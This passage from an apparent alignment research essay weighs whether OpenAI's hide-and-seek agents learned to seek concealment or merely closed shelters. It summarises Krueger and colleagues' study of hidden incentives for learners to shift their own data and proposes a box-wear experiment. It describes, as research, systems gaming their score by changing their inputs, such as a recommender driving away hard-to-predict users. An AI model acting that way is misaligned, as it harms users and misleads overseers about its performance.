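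The researchers also didn't measure any internal goal, so the hiders' behaviour during those 10 million games doesn't show whether they sought concealment or closed shelters. The hiders' continued success under training is therefore compatible with both the evolutionary argument and Pope's objections to it.

### An incentive to change one's own data

The reset at the end of each game also limits what agents can gain by changing their surroundings. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study learning systems that change the data they later receive. Suppose a news site scores a program on how well it predicts which articles people will click. The program can raise its score by predicting better or by driving away users who are hard to predict.

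An incentive is present if such behaviour would raise the score. It can still be hidden, in the researchers' terms, if the learning method wouldn't pick up the behaviour however long it trained. They tested this with an agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
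| Cooperated | +½ | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by ½ but raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −½. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so the agent should maximize only its current reward and defect. Agents trained with a simple learning method nearly always defected.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many agents now learned to cooperate, particularly in large populations with frequent replacement. The rewards in the table did not change, but the copying favoured agents that were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation.

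Q-learning, another standard method, sometimes produced cooperation without any copying. In three of five runs, agents kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. The method estimates how much reward usually follows each action. An agent that mostly repeats its previous action has usually cooperated just before it cooperates again, so the method overestimates the reward from cooperating.

To hide the incentive again, the researchers moved each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner received the benefit of its cooperation. This brought cooperation close to the original level in most cases, though with ten learners and replacement at every step it still reached as much as 20 per cent. Moving the learners didn't work well in a simulated news service, where population-based training made predictions more accurate but also made the users and their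 interests change faster.

Reinforcement learning normally encourages agents to change their own future inputs. A hider that locks a ramp during preparation does this and benefits later in the same game. It can't benefit from preparing the arena for the next game, because the arena resets between games.

Hiders could still benefit in the long run from what the seekers learn or fail to learn. They would be better off, for example, if the seekers never discovered ramps, but PPO credits an action only with rewards from the same game. If Krueger and colleagues' results carry over, the hiders should not learn to act on this incentive. They might if researchers trained many separate teams of hiders and kept copying those with the best scores over millions of games. Nobody appears to have tried this in hide-and-seek.

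### A better experiment

Researchers could test the evolutionary argument by extending the transparent-box test described earlier so that the hiders' own building makes the boxes transparent. Each time a box formed part of a closed shelter, it would become slightly easier to see through, and this change would carry over into later games. If hiders kept using the same boxes, seekers would gradually become able to see into their shelters. The fixed walls would stay opaque, so the hiders would always have somewhere to hide.

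The researchers would first train two kinds of hiders without any wear. One kind would learn in arenas where long boxes made the easiest shelters, and the other in arenas where cubes did. Hiders should learn to build forts in under seven hours at the pace of OpenAI's default run. After that, the seekers would stop learning, so only the boxes and the hiders could change. All later arenas would contain both kinds of box.

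Copies of each network would then go into four conditions, with training continued in two and stopped in two. In each pair, one group of hiders would face the wear it caused, and a second group would face a replay of the wear caused by the other kind of hider. Long-box builders in the replay condition would therefore find mostly worn cubes.

It matters that the replay comes from hiders with different preferences, because two identical networks that had stopped learning would wear out the same boxes on average, and swapping their records would make no difference. Using different kinds of hiders also captures an important part of the human case. People's taste for sugar influenced which foods they invented, so their new surroundings played on a preference they already had.

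The researchers would measure the original reward and the proportion of time that hiders spent in a closed shelter, whether or not it hid them. The two main explanations predict different results:

| Condition | Hiders that seek concealment | Hiders that seek closed shelters |
|---|---|---|
| Training stopped, own wear | Move to opaque boxes or walls and keep their reward | Stay in transparent shelters and lose most of their reward |
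| Training stopped, replayed wear | Keep their reward | Mostly use their still-opaque favourites and lose a little reward |
| Training continued, own wear | Keep their reward | Lose reward, then recover as they learn to avoid worn boxes |
| Training continued, replayed wear | Keep their reward | Lose a little reward, then recover |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that hiders get a reward of 0.6 per scored step before any wear. If training has stopped, their reward falls to 0.4 under replayed wear and −0.5 under wear they cause themselves, though they spend as much time in closed shelters as before. If training continues, the figures are 0.55 and 0.5. Wear they cause themselves therefore lowers their reward by 0.9 more than replayed wear does when training has stopped, but by only 0.05 more when it continues.

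This would strongly support the evolutionary argument, since the hiders' own preferences would have led them into surroundings where following those preferences was a poor way to earn reward. The support would be stronger if hiders also stayed in transparent shelters through long continued training, because then even regular scoring would have failed to correct them.

Pope's side would have a stronger case if hiders that had stopped learning moved behind the walls. Its case would also be stronger if these hiders lost the same amount of reward under both kinds of wear, provided the records showed that the two kinds of hiders had worn out different boxes. The loss would then look like an ordinary failure in unfamiliar conditions, and the fact that the agents had caused the change would not help explain it. As in the earlier test, the researchers would have to briefly retrain a copy of the hiders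 to check that they could learn to use the walls.

A recovery under continued training wouldn't favour either side, because both expect training to correct behaviour that keeps losing reward. OpenAI's original experiment belongs to this continued-training condition.

The researchers would also have to avoid selecting networks for their long-run scores during the experiment. Hiders that happened to spare their boxes would do better in later games, so repeatedly copying the winners could produce hiders that conserve boxes. The experiment would then test the incentive that Krueger and colleagues studied, and hiders might keep their reward for reasons unrelated to whether they had originally learned to seek concealment.
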